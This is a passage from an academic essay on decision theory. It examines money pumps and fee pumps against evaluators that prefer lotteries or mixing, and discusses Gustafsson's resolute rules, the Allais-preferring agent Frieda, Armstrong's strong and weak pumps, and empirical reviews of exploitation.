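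| Keep L, but trade R for the compromise | 0.605 | 0.205 | 0.35 |
| Trade L for the compromise, but keep R | 0.205 | 0.605 | 0.35 |
| Take the compromise either way | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.31 |

After the coin lands, nothing is uncertain, so the ex-ante and ex-post rules rank the options the same way. The compromise is worth 0.31 and the selected option 0.30, so a geometric evaluator that assesses its position afresh takes the compromise either way. It therefore follows the worst of the four plans, and each party expects 0.19 less than if the evaluator had kept the coin's result. This is the second half of the pump from 0.49 to 0.31, and it requires no exploiter.

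The argument works for every rule in the family. Because f is strictly concave, we can find a loss d and a slightly larger gain g for which

f(1 + g) + f(1 − d) < 2f(1).

The rule scores leaving two people at 1 above moving one up by g and the other down by d. Suppose a coin is tossed. After heads, Alice could have 1 + g and Bob 1 − d, and after tails their positions are reversed. In either case, both could have 1 instead. The rule picks 1 for both each time, but each person would expect 1 + (g − d)/2 from always taking the unequal outcome, which is more than 1. With the logarithm, the difference can be large. If the coin selects between (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1), each option is worth the same to the evaluator as 0.10 for both, so the evaluator trades it for a compromise that gives both 0.11. Each person's expectation falls from 0.505 to 0.11.

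Gustafsson concludes that the ex-ante rule has no real advantage here. If it is wrong to make a choice that lowers everyone's expectations, it should also be wrong to follow a plan that does so when a better plan is feasible.

A resolute version of the rule avoids the problem by evaluating whole plans from before the toss. But it needs a starting point, and Gustafsson considers two. If each agent starts from the first choice it ever faces, the problem returns when Alice chooses after heads and Bob after tails, because both start after the coin has landed. If everyone starts from the beginning of time, many people have no clear expectation of well-being, since they might never have existed.

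He also objects that an evaluator who follows the resolute rule abandons the worse off. After the coin selects L, the second party has 0.1, and the compromise would raise it to 0.31. The evaluator knows who is worse off but still refuses the compromise so that the first party can keep 0.9. This is a serious objection for someone who adopted the rule to give priority to the worse off. It matters less to someone who wanted each party to have a fair chance, since both have already had one.

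The resolute evaluator could ask why Gustafsson may appeal to expectations from before the toss when the evaluator may not. He replies that those expectations matter before the toss, to anyone who can foresee what the rule will recommend, but not afterwards. His tree begins with the coin toss, so nobody has a choice to make before it. If the parties could act then, they would have reason to. Each would pay up to 0.19 for a binding promise to keep the coin's result, and the fee pump exploits that willingness to pay.

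### What the agent wants from a lottery

All but the weakest of these standards depend on what the parties get or can expect to get. A defender of mixing may say that the agent also wants the lottery itself. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* bases a dilemma on this point, with an agent called Frieda who has the Allais preferences. Frieda foresees that she will later choose the safe option, so she pays a small sum to bind herself to the gamble she prefers at the start. In every state, she gets less than if she had taken the gamble without paying. Whether she has made a mistake depends on her ends, the things she wants for their own sake.

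If Frieda's ends include the prospects open to her at each moment, she serves them by paying at the start and would also serve them by playing safe later, so she never chooses badly. If her ends instead concern the prospects that were open at the start, including risks that are now over, she should take the gamble when the time comes and has no need to pay. If she cares about both, she has to compromise, but nothing requires her to change her preferences to remove the conflict.

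The composite agent can defend paying the 0.05 fee on the same grounds. It wanted each party to have an even chance, and paying the fee secured one.

This defence has a serious drawback, because it protects almost any choice. Someone might value certainty so much that they take a sure result over a gamble, even though every possible result of the gamble is better. Someone tossing a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy might refuse to add a free extra piece for one friend if she wins, because the friends would no longer have equal prospects. If attitudes to prospects are beyond criticism, we can't say that either person has chosen badly.

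Now suppose the agent's only ends are outcomes, and lotteries are just means to them. Frieda's sure loss is then a real fault, but she can avoid it without accepting the independence axiom. Her ends don't settle how much risk to take. In the paper's example, the Cookie Monster wants only cookies and likes them all equally, and may reasonably keep 40 cookies or give them up for a coin toss that pays 100. Frieda may likewise take the gamble later, even though she happens to prefer the safe option, or play safe and not pay to bind herself. Either choice avoids the sure loss.

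Frieda's later choice is between a gamble and a sure sum, but the composite agent's last choice is between L-minus and R, which are both certain, and it ranks R higher. If outcomes define its ends, keeping L-minus goes against them, so the agent can and must refuse the fee and take R. R is worth 0.300, while the two possible results of paying are worth about 0.18 and 0.21.

A toss between L-minus and R leads to an outcome worth either 0.283 or 0.300, while choosing R leads to 0.300 for certain. An agent that cares only about outcomes and ranks them this way should not prefer the toss. This follows from state-wise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it leads to at least as good an outcome in every state and a better one in some state. Most critics of expected utility theory accept this principle. So if only outcomes matter, dominance is enough to show that the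 composite agent's preference for mixing is unfounded, without a fee or a money pump.

This does not count against every preference for mixing. The preferences of the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = √p satisfy state-wise dominance, and after the toss it chooses between a gamble and a sure sum, so it can escape as Frieda does.

A defender of the composite agent therefore has to say that chances matter as well as outcomes. That may clear the agent of inconsistency, but the parties have ends of their own, and the fee leaves each with 0.05 less in every state than it could have had. A party that cares only about its own utility is no better off because the composite agent served its own ends at every moment.

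### Paying once and paying twice

If chances do matter, we can ask what each payment buys. Suppose the agent holds L, so the second party has 0.10 and no prospect of more. If each party pays 0.05 for a coin toss, both have an expected 0.45 after the payment. The payment buys them equal chances, and it is a price of fairness if they have no cheaper way to toss. A second toss doesn't change those chances, so the payment for it is wasted, judged from the starting point.

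An agent that evaluates its position afresh after the first toss will want to toss again, because one party is now far ahead. But if that inequality is a reason to toss again, so is the inequality after the next toss. On this view of fairness, no toss ever settles the matter, so the view can't justify the money the agent spends on tosses.

In the pump from 0.49 to 0.31, the parties started equal and each gave up 0.18. Neither ever had a chance of 0.90, because the agent was going to sell the result whichever way the coin landed. An agent that values chances has therefore wasted its money here too.

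The fee pump is different because the coin's result stands once the agent has paid, so each party gets a real half-chance of doing well. But the agent has paid 0.05 for something that would have been free if it could trust itself to leave the result alone.

### A practical danger or a sign of conflict

A money pump can be a danger to the agent's wealth or a sign that its preferences conflict. If it is only a sign, the amount lost doesn't matter. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers the objection that a pump may take only a negligible sum, and answers that any payment for something the agent could have kept is enough.

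The size of the possible loss matters a great deal in judging the danger. Gustafsson shows that for some agents with cyclic preferences, a longer chain of offers can raise the payment above $1,000,000. By contrast, the fee that protects a toss is capped, at 0.195 for each party in our example. An agent with a slight preference for mixing can lose only a small amount each time.

How often an exploiter can repeat the scheme also matters. In the forum post *Money pumping*, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes strong pumps from weak ones. A strong pump returns both sides to their exact starting positions, apart from the fee, before any lottery resolves, so the exploiter can start again at once. A weak pump leaves the agent where it would have been without trading, minus the fee, but some lottery may have resolved, so the exploiter can collect only once for each set-up.

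Armstrong argues that an agent with complete, continuous and transitive preferences is immune to strong pumps, and is open to weak ones exactly when it violates independence. A geometric evaluator has such preferences, so only weak pumps work on it. This limits the loss when the lottery comes from the world. Alice and Bob wait only once for the job in California, so an exploiter can use the wait against them only once.

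The limit is much less useful when the exploiter supplies the coin. In the pump that starts and ends with R, each party loses 0.02 or 0.025. This is not a strong pump, because the coin has landed, but the exploiter can use another coin and start over. With losses of that size, the scheme works at least three times before the poorer party has no more utility to give up.

In the comments on the post, Armstrong considers people who dislike uncertainty and pay to remove it. He says he is either pumping them or selling them relief from worry. He thinks most people feel at the time that they are getting a service, but feel afterwards that he has pumped them, especially if he does it repeatedly. He gives no data for this, but it fits the difference between paying for one toss and paying for two.

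There is little evidence that people lose money without end in this way. For *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the literature on cyclic preferences, money pumps and Dutch books. None of the 107 articles they found showed that anyone had been continually exploited.

They also looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose you choose lottery A over lottery B but price A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell you B for $5, exchange it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving you $2 poorer. Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four tested whether people lost money because of them. In one of those experiments, a third of choices were reversals at first, but the share fell by half after three rounds of this kind of trading and to below 5% after nine. In another, only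 2 of 54 participants still showed reversals after three rounds.

Arkes and colleagues warn that the lack of evidence for losses does not show that there are none, because few researchers had looked and those who found nothing may have had trouble publishing. The review also covers a different kind of inconsistency. It uses "independence" to mean that adding a third option should not reverse a choice between two others, and the experiments on repeated trading did not test a preference for mixing. Someone who prefers a coin toss might learn just as quickly, but they could learn either to stop wanting the toss or to keep the result after tossing.
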